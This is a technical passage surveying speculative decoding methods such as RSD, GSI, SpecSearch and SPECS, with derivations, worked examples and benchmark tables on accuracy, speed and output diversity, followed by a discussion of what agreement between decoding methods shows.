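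The draft model's output distribution may differ from the target model's, and the effect on diversity depends on how much the check corrects for this difference. Suppose a problem has two equally good methods, A and B. The draft model uses A 90% of the time, while the target model uses each method half the time. A reward model gives both methods the same high score.

### Standard speculative decoding

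Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, introduced the basic technique, which needs no reward model. Let q be the draft model's probabilities for the next token and p the target model's. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) sets out one round as follows:

1. The draft model writes K tokens.
2. The target model computes its own probabilities at all these positions in a single pass.
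3. From left to right, the algorithm accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts all K tokens, it draws one more from p.

Each round runs the target model once and produces between 1 and K + 1 tokens. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, a 38-token sentence took nine passes.

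The output has exactly the target model's distribution. A token x can appear in two ways. The draft model may propose it and the algorithm accept it, which has probability q(x)·min(1, p(x)/q(x)), or min(p(x), q(x)). Otherwise, x may be the replacement after a rejection. The overall chance of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(p, q), which equals Σ max(0, p − q). This is also the sum that normalises the replacement probabilities, so the two cancel and replacements contribute max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The total is

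min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

In the example, if A and B are single tokens, the draft model proposes A 90% of the time and the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.5/0.9, so accepted As make up 50% of the output. The algorithm accepts every B, which adds 10%. It rejects the other 40% of proposals and always replaces them with B, because only B is more likely under the target model than under the draft model, so the output is split evenly between A and B. A poorly matched draft model slows generation but doesn't change output diversity.

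*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common shortcut that draws the replacement from p itself. In the example, half of the replacements would be A, raising A's share to 70%.

### Accepting drafts by their reward

The exact rule rejects many good drafts because the target model would rarely have written them. It also reproduces the target model's mistakes. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of Chinese school mathematics problems. The draft model scored 75.2% and the larger target model 72.3%. Speculative decoding scored 73.3%, close to the target model's score.

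Their method, RSD, gives up the exact match and lets a PRM decide:

1. The draft model writes one reasoning step.
2. The PRM gives the step a score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score is at least δ, usually 0.7, RSD keeps the step. Otherwise, the target model writes a new step, which RSD keeps without a further check.

More generally, RSD can keep a draft with score r with some probability ω(r). The next step then comes from a mixture of the two models:

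P(y) = ω(r(y))·P_draft(y) + ν·P_target(y)

Here ν is the chance that RSD rejects the draft, which is 1 minus the average of ω over the draft model's steps.

In the example, both methods pass, so ω is 1, ν is 0 and the mixture is the draft model's distribution. RSD uses A 90% of the time, and the target model's even split has no effect. Rejections would move the output only slightly toward that split. If a tenth of the drafts contained a mistake and the target model rewrote them, A's share would fall from 90% to 86%.

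Liao and colleagues prove that a sharp threshold on the draft's reward gives the highest expected reward when there is a limit on how often the target model may generate text. Keeping a draft gives its reward r, and rejecting it gives the target model's average reward R. Without a limit, RSD should therefore keep a draft whenever r is at least R. A tight limit lowers the threshold because RSD then has to keep some drafts with rewards below R.

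This also explains how RSD can beat the target model. Suppose R is 0.8 and the drafts' rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.8, RSD keeps a fifth of the drafts, whose average reward is 0.9, and the overall average is 0.82. But these are the PRM's scores, so they don't measure the PRM's errors or show which methods RSD keeps.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over six mathematics and science benchmarks. RSD used a PRM with 7 billion parameters and a threshold of 0.7. Best-of-N sampled 16 or 64 answers from the draft model.

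| Draft and target models | Best-of-N, draft model | Speculative decoding | Target model alone | RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 64.8 | 64.6 | 65.3 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | 68.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | 58.2 | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3, 1B and 8B | 38.8 | 41.1 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

RSD scored within about a point of the target model in every row. Speculative decoding should match the target model but scored slightly lower, which Liao and colleagues attribute to rounding errors.

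The main benefit of RSD is that it saves compute. With the 7B and 72B models on MATH500, it needed up to 4.4 times fewer arithmetic operations than the target model alone and scored 88.0%, while the target model scored 85.6%. It did less well on open-ended instructions, where no suitable PRM was available and an outcome reward model scored the steps instead. Its answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 18.9% of comparisons, compared with 24.5% for the target model and 7.1% for the draft model.

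With the 1.5B and 7B mathematics models, the draft model wrote the entire solution to 48% of MATH500 problems, including 84% of the easiest and 19% of the hardest. Any variety in RSD's answers to easy problems would therefore come almost entirely from the draft model. Liao and colleagues did not measure diversity, and they ran RSD at temperature 0, which gives the same answer on every run apart from rounding effects.

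A fixed threshold can also waste computation by the target model. *Arbitrage* (2025) points out that a low score triggers a rewrite even when the target model is unlikely to do better. It proposes rewriting a step only when the target model is expected to produce a better one.

### Correcting the reward for the draft model

*Vanguard* (2026) describes a general scheme in which the draft model proposes several steps and a judge selects one or rejects them all. RSD is this scheme with a single draft. Guided Speculative Inference (GSI), from Geuter and colleagues, uses several drafts and also corrects for the difference between the two models.

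GSI aims for the target model's tilted distribution. Multiplying and dividing its weights by the draft model's probability gives

π_target(y)·exp(β·r(y)) = π_draft(y)·exp(β·r̃(y))

r̃(y) = r(y) + (1/β)·log(π_target(y) / π_draft(y))

Tilting the draft model by the corrected reward r̃ is therefore the same as tilting the target model by r. The correction lowers the reward of steps that the draft model writes too often and raises it for steps that it writes too rarely. For each reasoning step, GSI does the following:

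1. The draft model writes N versions of the step.
2. The PRM scores each version, and the target model computes its probability in one pass.
3. GSI selects one version at random, with probability proportional to exp(β·r̃).
4. If the selected version's corrected reward is at least 0.5, GSI keeps it. Otherwise, the target model writes N versions, and GSI applies soft best-of-N to them using the ordinary reward.

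Suppose the PRM scores both A and B at 0.9, and β is 20, as in the experiments. The corrected rewards are 0.87 for A and 0.98 for B, which gives each B nine times the weight of each A. This offsets the draft model's nine-to-one preference for A, so with enough drafts GSI approaches an even split.

With few drafts, however, B may not appear. With four drafts, the probability that none is B is 0.9⁴, or 66%. GSI then has to select A, and it doesn't fall back on the target model because A's corrected reward of 0.87 is well above the threshold.

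| Method | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speculative decoding | 50% | 50% |
| RSD | 90% | 10% |
| GSI, 4 drafts | 73% | 27% |
| GSI, 16 drafts | 57% | 43% |
| GSI, 64 drafts | 52% | 48% |

Extra drafts would not help RSD in this example. Their rewards are equal, so choosing among them by reward alone would preserve the draft model's proportions.

The even split also depends on the PRM giving both methods the same score. If A scored 0.1 higher than B at β = 20, A's relative weight would increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and a perfect sampler from the target model's tilted distribution would use A 88% of the time.

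### How many drafts the guarantee requires

Geuter and colleagues prove that GSI's output distribution for one step, without the fallback to the target model, is within a KL divergence of ε from the tilted distribution if

N ≥ ((χ² + 1)·exp(2β·r_max) − 1) / (exp(ε) − 1)

Here r_max is the highest possible reward, and χ² measures how poorly the draft model covers the target model:

χ² = Σ π_target(y)² / π_draft(y) − 1

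It is zero if the models are identical and 1.78 in the example with A and B. It becomes very large if the target model often writes something that the draft model hardly ever writes.

With the experiments' settings of β = 20 and rewards up to 1, exp(2β·r_max) is e⁴⁰, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁷. Even with identical models and a loose ε of 1, the theorem requires 1.4 × 10¹⁷ drafts per step, while the experiments used at most 256. In an appendix, Geuter and colleagues advise against using the theorem to choose settings, since the bound may not be tight. Their example of a practical value uses β = 1, χ² = 2 and ε = 0.1, which requires about 201 drafts.

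The proof itself shows where most of the excess comes from. Let w = exp(β·r)·π_target/π_draft be the weight of a draft. The average of w over the draft model's steps is Z, the normalising constant of the tilted distribution. An intermediate step in the proof is equivalent to

KL ≤ log(1 + Var[w] / (N·Z²))

This is the earlier bound for soft best-of-N with w in place of exp(β·r). To get the final theorem, the proof replaces every reward in the numerator with the maximum possible reward and Z with its minimum possible value, 1. But if most steps have high rewards, Z is also very large, and the large factors cancel. In the example with A and B, the rewards are equal and cancel completely, leaving log(1 + 1.78/N). This falls below 0.1 at N = 17, whereas the theorem requires N to be about 6 × 10¹⁸.

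The intermediate bound is more informative about real difficulties. If the tilted distribution favours only one draft in a thousand, the bound requires roughly 9,500 drafts for ε = 0.1. Best-of-N has a similar limit, but here the relevant probability is the draft model's.

Geuter and colleagues estimated χ² on 50 MATH500 problems, using 64 drafts per step. The average was 1.48 for one pair of models and 3.91 for another, with maximums of 109 and 155. These estimates come from the draft model's own samples, so they can miss the outputs that contribute most to χ². Suppose the draft model used B only 0.1% of the time, while the target model still used it half of the time. The true χ² would be about 249, but 94% of the time a set of 64 drafts would contain no B, and the estimate would then be 0.25.

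Using several draft models makes such gaps less likely. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (Rowan and Khisti, 2026) samples drafts from different models and computes the weights by dividing by the average of the draft models' probabilities. Suppose a second draft model uses A 10% of the time and B 90%. If each model writes two of the four drafts, the chance that none uses B drops from 66% to 0.8%, and the output is split evenly between A and B.

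In experiments, Rowan and Khisti combined a mathematics model, a general model and a coding model, each with 1.5 billion parameters. For the same number of drafts, the combination had coverage comparable to that of a single well-chosen draft model. Combining models therefore mainly protects against a poor choice of draft model. Computing the weights takes more work, because every draft model must score every draft.

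### Accuracy, speed and acceptance

Geuter and colleagues compared GSI with RSD and with two versions of soft best-of-N applied to each step, one in which the draft model writes all the candidates and one in which the target model does. The table shows results for 16 candidates per step. Accuracy is the average over five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in science and technology. Times are the seconds per step multiplied by the number of steps.

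| Draft and target models | Method | Drafts accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | Soft best-of-N, draft model | – | 57.8 | 5.4 |
| | RSD | 97.3 | 58.7 | 6.3 |
| | GSI | 82.0 | 60.0 | 8.2 |
| | Soft best-of-N, target model | – | 62.1 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 14B | Soft best-of-N, draft model | – | 58.5 | 26.4 |
| | RSD | 98.2 | 60.9 | 27.8 |
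| | GSI | 91.5 | 66.9 | 33.3 |
| | Soft best-of-N, target model | – | 69.4 | 45.1 |

RSD was the fastest and least accurate of the three methods, the target model was the slowest and most accurate, and GSI fell between them on both measures. With pools of 4 and 16 drafts, RSD accepted 95% to 98% of drafts and GSI accepted 77% to 92%. With 256 drafts, RSD's acceptance rate approached 100%, which made it practically the same as soft best-of-N with the draft model.

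Part of GSI's lead over RSD may come from using the target model more. With the Qwen2.5-Math models and 16 drafts, the target model wrote 18% of GSI's steps but under 3% of RSD's. A higher threshold would have made RSD use the target model more, so a fairer test would tune both methods to use it equally often. Testing GSI without the fallback isolates the effect of the correction better. With few drafts, this version was clearly less accurate than full GSI, but the difference shrank as the number of drafts grew.

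GSI's speed advantage also shrinks as the number of drafts grows. With the Qwen2.5-Math models and 4 drafts, GSI took 22% less time per problem than the target model. It took about the same time with 64 drafts and 15% longer with 256, partly because its solutions had more steps. For this pair of models, GSI saves the least time when it has enough drafts to include rare methods.

The PRM takes a significant share of the running time, and Geuter and colleagues expect a smaller PRM to make GSI faster. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) avoids this overhead by using signals from the draft and target models instead of an external scorer.

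### Correct steps rejected for their wording

The correction in GSI sometimes catches mistakes that the PRM misses. In one solution, the draft model rounded 233/43 to 5.5, and the PRM gave the step a score of 0.998. The corrected reward was 0.148, which means the step was about 24 million times less likely under the target model than under the draft model. GSI rejected the step, and the target model wrote the correct value, 5.4186. RSD accepted the rounded figure and got the answer wrong.

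However, Geuter and colleagues show that GSI sometimes rejects correct steps because the target model would have worded them differently. At β = 20 and a threshold of 0.5, GSI rejects a step with a perfect PRM score if it is more than e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely under the draft model as under the target model. Long steps can easily be rejected for wording alone because small differences multiply across tokens: a 50-token step reaches this limit if the draft model gives each token a probability 22% higher on average.

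These rejections slow decoding because the target model has to generate the step again. They also remove some wording that only the draft model would use. It is unclear whether they remove different methods, because an unusual phrase and an unusual idea can both lower a text's probability. Geuter and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and acceptance, but not diversity.

### Breadth within a step but not across steps

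GSI may compare 256 versions of a step, but like blockwise selection, it keeps only one prefix after each step, so it has breadth within a step but not across steps. RSD also keeps a single prefix, so neither method can switch to B after a solution has started with A.

Small biases at each step also compound over a solution. Suppose it involves ten separate choices like the one between A and B, and the PRM rates both options equally highly each time. The target model would choose A all ten times in 0.1% of runs, GSI with four drafts in 4.5%, and RSD in 35%.

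Drafting can be combined with keeping several prefixes. In *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues (2026) use the draft model to extend every prefix, or particle, in a particle filter. They multiply each particle's weight by the ratio of its probability under the target model to its probability under the draft model, and resample when the weights become too uneven. Their method uses no reward. It ran 2.36 times as fast as standard speculative decoding, with accuracy within 3% of the target model's. Unlike standard speculative decoding, it only approximates the target model's distribution, and resampling can still remove prefixes.

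### SpecSearch and SPECS

*Accelerating Large Language Model Reasoning via Speculative Search* (Wang, Wang, et al., 2025) introduces SpecSearch, which uses drafting inside beam search or Monte Carlo tree search. The small model drafts several versions of the next step, and a PRM scores them. The large model, sped up by standard speculative decoding, replaces each draft that scores below a threshold. The search algorithm then selects among the accepted drafts and the replacements as usual, so SpecSearch, unlike RSD and GSI, can carry several prefixes forward.

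The threshold is a running estimate of the large model's average PRM score. If the estimate is at least as high as the true average, every accepted draft scores at least the true average, and replacements match it on average. The candidates' expected score is then no lower than if the large model had written them all. Wang and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the estimate stays high enough, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution and that the large model's average score falls from step to step.

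This guarantee covers average scores but not variety. In the example with A and B, all drafts pass, and a pool of six contains no B 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% if the large model had written the pool. A beam search can therefore start with little variety in its pool, before it has pruned anything.

SpecSearch and an ordinary search with the large model both solved 87% of 100 problems from MATH, using Qwen models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. SpecSearch took 82 seconds per problem, while the ordinary search took 276. On 100 problems from GSM8K, SpecSearch solved 96% and the ordinary search solved 97%. The paper attributes the loss mainly to misleading steps that the PRM scored too highly. The evaluation covered accuracy and speed, but not diversity.

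In SPECS (Cemri et al.), the target model writes the candidates at first, which reverses the usual order. Once a candidate's PRM score exceeds a threshold, the draft model takes over and the target model only checks the drafts. SPECS selects among them at random with weights proportional to exp(β·r)·π_target/π_draft, as in GSI, and carries one prefix forward.

This order is based on a test in which the target model wrote the first eight steps of each solution. When the PRM score at that point was at least 0.5, the draft model finished almost as many solutions correctly as the target model did. Below that score, the draft model almost never succeeded.

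Starting with the target model may also protect diversity. If a solution commits to method A or B in its opening steps, the target model makes that choice, and SPECS uses each method half the time. The draft model's preference for A matters only if the choice comes after the switch.

Cemri and colleagues prove that SPECS approaches the target model's tilted distribution as the number of candidates grows. Their proof assumes an ideal PRM whose scores equal the change in (1/β)·log V at each step, where V is the exact lookahead value defined earlier. Under this assumption, the guarantee covers whole solutions, whereas the theorem for GSI covers a single step. But a real PRM only approximates these scores, and the bound again contains the factor exp(2β·r_max).

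SPECS reduced latency by up to 18% compared with beam search by the target model, with similar or better accuracy. Geuter and colleagues compared the published SPECS results with those of their own method, GSI, for the same models. GSI scored higher on MATH500, by 11.5 points with 4 candidates and 2.9 points with 16. SPECS scored higher on OlympiadBench, by 1.6 points with 4 candidates and 3.2 points with 16. These differences are only a rough guide because the two papers used different subsets of problems. The main results for SPECS cover accuracy and latency, so they do not show whether the early steps preserve variety.

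### Building the reward into the draft model

In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) use no reward model during generation. They first fine-tune the draft model on human preferences. Its new probabilities should then equal its old ones multiplied by a factor that reflects the reward. The target model remains unchanged and checks the drafts token by token, so the method keeps only one candidate text throughout.

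The method accepts a draft token with probability min(1, p/q_old), where p is the target model's probability for the token and q_old is the draft model's probability before fine-tuning on preference data. After a rejection, it draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, q_new·(p/q_old − 1)), where q_new is the draft model's probability after fine-tuning. Because the check uses q_old instead of q_new, it doesn't reject a token more often just because fine-tuning made that token more likely. Standard speculative decoding, which uses q_new, would undo the effect of fine-tuning and reject far more draft tokens. With one pair of models, its acceptance rate fell from 33% to 8% after the draft model was fine-tuned.

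Li and colleagues state that the output follows the target model's tilted distribution exactly if the draft model's fine-tuning was perfect. Their proof treats p·q_new/q_old as a probability distribution, but these products need not add up to 1. Suppose the target model is evenly split between A and B, and fine-tuning towards B changes the draft model from 90% A and 10% B to an even split. The implied reward factors are 0.56 for A and 5 for B. Multiplying the target model's probabilities by these factors and normalising gives B a 90% share, but the algorithm returns B only 72% of the time, so in this example the output is more varied than the intended distribution. If fine-tuning had left the draft model unchanged, the method would return an even split and would differ from standard speculative decoding only in the extra token after a fully accepted draft.

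In tests on dialogue, a separate reward model rated the answers. The table shows the average score it gave and the seconds per answer. Best-of-N used 10 answers for Llama-3 and 5 for the OPT models.

| Target model | Target model alone | Best-of-N | Standard speculative decoding | Fine-tuned draft model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.63 (6.5 s) | 6.37 (58.0 s) | 5.74 (7.6 s) | 6.14 (10.7 s) |
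| OPT-6.7B | 3.21 (5.5 s) | 3.28 (22.7 s) | 2.00 (3.1 s) | 3.88 (7.8 s) |
| OPT-13B | 3.13 (9.5 s) | 3.49 (69.4 s) | 3.85 (14.9 s) | 4.06 (13.6 s) |

The method was three to five times as fast as best-of-N, but the improvements in score are uncertain. Standard speculative decoding should score the same as the target model alone, yet it scored 1.21 points lower with OPT-6.7B and 0.72 higher with OPT-13B. These differences are about as large as the new method's gains, and each figure comes from a single run. The evaluation did not measure diversity, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning the draft model made the answers more alike.

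## What agreement between methods shows: better answers or a narrower search

Methods that work very differently often reach similar scores. On the bracket task, VGB and a search that took the best of 32 tokens were both about 93% accurate, but VGB found 137 different correct answers and the other search found one. Interpreting a tie like this is easier if we know exactly what is equal and why.

### Equal scores, equal distributions and identical texts

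If two methods each solve 78 of 100 problems, they may solve the same 78 or have as few as 56 in common.

| Relationship between the two sets of results | Both solve | Only the first solves | Only the second solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same problems | 78 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| As different as possible | 56 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Independent successes | 61 | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Two runs of a single method | 68 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

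The last row is for a hypothetical method that always solves 60 easy problems and solves each of the 40 harder ones 45% of the time. Two runs of this method share more solved problems than they would if their successes were independent, because both runs solve all the easy ones. If two different methods also shared 68 problems, their overlap would be the same as that between two runs of one method. Two runs of the same method are therefore a better baseline than independence.

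Ji and colleagues found a near-tie between two methods when they tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Majority voting over 16 answers scored 78.9%, and a single answer from a version fine-tuned with GRPO scored 78.5%, a difference of two problems. The scores were this close even though voting relies on varied answers and GRPO makes answers more alike. On the programming problems of HumanEval, voting scored 59.1% and GRPO scored 53.7%.

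Equal output distributions are a stronger form of agreement. Both methods return each possible answer with the same probability, so their average scores must also match. Their outputs can still differ on a given run. If both methods return A half of the time and B half of the time, independent runs of the two methods will give the same answer only half of the time.

Two methods can produce different sets of answers even when each single answer has the same distribution. Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, builds on arithmetic sampling. This technique arranges the possible texts around a circle, gives each an arc proportional to its probability, and picks K evenly spaced points after a random rotation. Each point alone is an ordinary sample from the base model. But if two answers, A and B, each cover half of the circle, two opposite points always give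 one of each, while two independent draws do so half of the time.

Sato also reorders the vocabulary so that tokens with similar meanings are neighbours, which makes it less likely that two points land on "christmas" and "Christmas". On ProtoQA, a set of everyday questions with many acceptable answers, three answers chosen this way covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more of the common human answers than three independent draws. Most of that gain came from the even spacing, since the new order added at most 0.33 points.

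Identical texts can be weak evidence, even though they are the most striking kind of agreement. Two people asked to complete "as busy as a ..." will often give the same answer even if they have nothing else in common. A match between two long proofs would be much more surprising.

### Why methods agree

At least five causes can produce agreement, and they make different predictions about what happens when something changes.

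| Cause | More candidates | Different reward model | Different base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The methods sample from the same target distribution | Agreement grows, and output diversity settles at the target's level | All methods move to the same new target | All methods move to the same new target |
| The reward model has one favourite answer | Agreement grows, output diversity falls towards zero, and true reward may fall | The methods agree on a different answer | Little changes if the new model can write the favourite |
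| The base model can't supply anything better | Scores and coverage level off | Unsolved problems mostly stay unsolved | The set of solvable problems changes |
| The benchmark is near its ceiling | Scores barely change | Scores barely change | Scores barely change among strong models |
| The methods find correct answers | True reward rises | An equally accurate reward model leads to the same answers | A capable model reaches the same answers |

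Two methods can agree because they sample from the same distribution or because they both search for the highest-reward answer. The earlier example with four answers shows how often they would agree in each case. With β = log 4, D has a probability of 57% under the tilted distribution. Two perfect samplers from this distribution would give the same answer in 42% of paired runs, whereas two perfect searches for the highest reward would both return D every time. This difference shrinks as β grows, which makes the two causes hard to tell apart. At β = log 16, the two samplers already match in 78% of runs.

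Different searches can favour the same answer even when it is no better than its rivals. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) had 25 people rate each of 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts, then compared their ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The scores correlated less with human ratings among answers that people considered similarly good. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because noise accounts for more of the variation in ratings when real differences are small. But a search still picks the highest-scoring of these answers, so searches that use the same reward model tend to pick the same one.

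Decoding methods can also agree because the model they share gives similar answers before any selection takes place. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* reports that ten answers from the pretrained Llama-3-8B formed 8.13 groups by meaning on average, compared with 2.58 for its fine-tuned version, whose answers had much higher average quality. Two methods applied to the fine-tuned model therefore have fewer distinct answers to choose from, however they search.

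A model that answers every question correctly can still score below 100% on a benchmark if some of the answer keys are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with over 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models tested chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. In six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But most of the 160 questions that all 37 models missed had a valid key.

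Similar scores across methods don't prove that a benchmark is near its ceiling. Azizi and colleagues compared ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling and two more elaborate samplers on Phi-3.5-mini. Scores ranged from 85.5% to 89.9% on GSM8K and from 40.0% to 51.4% on MATH500. The highest-scoring method made 30% fewer errors than the lowest-scoring one on GSM8K, compared with 19% fewer on MATH500, even though the GSM8K scores were closer together.

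### Tests that separate the causes

One way to test whether agreement reflects better answers is to score the returned answers with something the search never used, such as an answer key, unit tests or human raters. If the reward model's scores rise and the outside scores don't, the methods probably agree because they all select the kind of answer the reward model scores highly. Another language model is a less reliable judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that model judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A judge from the same family as the reward model may therefore score the same answers highly.

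Comparing a search's coverage with that of repeated sampling shows whether the search finds correct answers that the base model would otherwise miss. The comparison should give both methods equal compute, including compute used on discarded candidates, and should be repeated at several compute budgets. In the experiments by Yu, Li and Wang, search did better than repeated sampling with one finished answer but worse with 32.

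An oracle is an imaginary selector that always picks a correct answer if the pool contains one. If real methods score close to the oracle, the base model is probably what limits them. If they all fall short by the same amount, their shared reward model is a likelier explanation. In the study by Cinquin and colleagues, best-of-8 and beam search tied well below the score an oracle would get on eight independent samples, so the base model's limits can't fully explain the tie.

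Oracle scores, which count a question as correct if any model answers it correctly, can be misleading on multiple-choice questions because guesses are often right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reported an oracle score of 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%, and a majority vote scored 84.3%. The paper interprets the gap as knowledge that voting fails to recover. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be correct 98.7% of the time. Oracle scores are more informative for problems with numerical answers, which are harder to guess.

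Measuring overlap requires results for each problem, not just totals. Wrong answers are often more informative than right ones, because correct solutions to an equation must end with the same number, while wrong ones could end with almost any. If two models both answer a four-option question wrongly and choose randomly among the wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much more agreement than that, reaching 97% for two closely related Llama models. Agreement was also higher between accurate models. However, random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

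Published comparisons of decoding methods rarely include this kind of overlap. *Reactivating Test-Time Scaling for Plane Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) counts distinct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. With up to 40 predictions per problem, beam search produced two or more different answers more often than temperature sampling did. The paper suggests that this variety helped majority voting find the correct answer. The count covers the candidate pool, not repeated runs, but it shows that beam search does not always give a narrower pool than sampling.

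Repeated runs show how much of a difference or tie between two methods is due to chance. Suppose two methods each solve 78% of 500 problems and overlap as in the last row of the first table. The difference between their scores has a standard error of about two points, so an observed tie is compatible with a true difference of almost four points. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) reran its sampler and a baseline with eight random seeds. The sampler's gains on MATH500 were statistically significant, while the two methods scored about the same on HumanEval and GPQA.

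### GSI and the target model

As the number of drafts grows, GSI's accuracy approaches that of soft best-of-N with the target model. Geuter and colleagues write that this "empirically verifies Theorem 1", their result that GSI without its fallback approaches the target model's tilted distribution. The trend is what we would expect if both methods approximate the same distribution. The version without the fallback also gained the most from extra drafts and was the only method still improving at around 256 drafts.

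But accuracy can't confirm that the distributions match. In the earlier example with two correct methods, A and B, RSD used A 90% of the time and standard speculative decoding used it half the time, yet both would score 100%.

A preference for the same steps could also explain GSI's results. Every method in the experiments used the same PRM, and β was 20. At that setting, a step that scores 0.35 higher than another gets about 1,100 times the weight if the rest of the corrected reward is equal. GSI and soft best-of-N may therefore often select the same high-scoring step, even if their distributions differ elsewhere. The results held for two pairs of models, but we would expect that under either explanation. Replacing the PRM only in the final evaluation would test whether the answers are better, while replacing it during the search would test whether the two methods' results still change together.

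On some datasets GSI did better than the target model with soft best-of-N, which the theorem doesn't predict. If both methods had reached the same distribution, any difference between them would be chance. With a limited number of candidates, soft best-of-N is also an approximation, so either method could be further from the target distribution.

Testing whether GSI and soft best-of-N have the same distribution could take little extra computation, because the test could use probabilities that GSI already computes. It would average the logarithm of the ratio of each returned step's probability under the target model to its probability under the draft model. In the example, this logarithm is −0.59 for A and 1.61 for B, so an even split gives an average of 0.51, while returning A 90% of the time gives −0.37. If the two methods had the same distribution, their averages would match on any given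 prefix, so a mismatch would prove that the distributions differ. They could still differ even if the averages matched.

### Single answers and coverage in power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, provide stronger evidence because they measured coverage as well as accuracy. Their method uses no reward model and aims to sample from the power distribution described earlier, with α = 4.

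The method extends an answer by 192 tokens at a time. After each extension, it makes ten Metropolis–Hastings moves like those described for particle filters. Each move rewrites the text from a random position using the base model at a low temperature. With enough moves, the output follows the power distribution.

The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved with one answer each. The GRPO version had trained on mathematics problems from MATH.

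| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling and GRPO have similar scores, especially on GPQA, where they differ by two questions. Lowering the temperature accounts for about three quarters of power sampling's gain on MATH500.

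The methods differ in coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. On MATH500, power sampling had higher coverage than both the base model and GRPO with several answers per problem. With many answers, the base model caught up with power sampling, while GRPO levelled off below both.

This suggests power sampling mostly makes correct answers more likely on problems that the base model can already solve sometimes. If it raises the success rate of a single attempt at a problem from 20% to 70%, the chance of solving the problem at least once in 16 attempts rises only from 97% to nearly 100%. GRPO's lower coverage means it almost never solves some problems that the base model solves occasionally. If GRPO's success rate on such a problem is 1%, 16 attempts include a correct answer only 15% of the time.

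Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Power sampling matches the base model's coverage at 16 answers each, but its 16 samples use as many tokens as about 141 ordinary answers. With the tokens needed for one power sample, a user could also draw about nine answers from the GRPO model. According to Azizi and colleagues, the GRPO model's coverage at nine answers is close to 90%, well above the 74.8% accuracy of one power sample. This advantage is useful only if something can identify the correct answer among the nine.

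Karan and Du also plotted how likely the returned answers were under the base model. GRPO's answers clustered at the highest likelihoods, while those from power sampling were more spread out, which Karan and Du take as a sign of greater diversity. But the plot combines answers to different problems, so a method that repeated a single answer for each problem could still produce a wide spread. The coverage curves are better evidence of diversity.

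### Two samplers with the same target

Azizi and colleagues compared this Metropolis–Hastings sampler with their particle filter, which is designed to sample from the same power distribution. On MATH500, the two coverage curves were nearly identical for every number of answers from 1 to 16. They conclude that the methods have the same target and produce comparably diverse solutions.

The result is consistent with a common target, but methods that are good at different problems can have the same coverage curve. If one method solves problem X 90% of the time and problem Y 10% of the time, and another does the reverse, their coverage curves are identical for every number of answers. The curves also don't show how the correct solutions differ from each other or which wrong answers appear.

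Other results from the same study suggest that at least one of the samplers hadn't reached the target distribution. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, the particle filter scored 87.6% and the Metropolis–Hastings sampler 81.5%. Exact samples from the same distribution would have the same expected accuracy, and the standard deviation of the filter's scores between runs was at most 0.35 points.

Comparing scores across papers is riskier still. For ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, Karan and Du report 32.9%, and Azizi and colleagues report 64.0%. The evaluation set-up can evidently affect scores more than the choice of sampler does, so two methods from different papers may get the same score by accident.

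*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) instead trains a model to produce the power distribution directly. Searching with 16 candidates improved the untrained model by 12.4 points. Training improved it by 11.6 points with a single answer, and adding search to the trained model gained only 1.6 more. This would be expected if search and training lead to the same distribution, because a model already close to it would gain little from extra breadth. It would also happen if the base model limited both approaches, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

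### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

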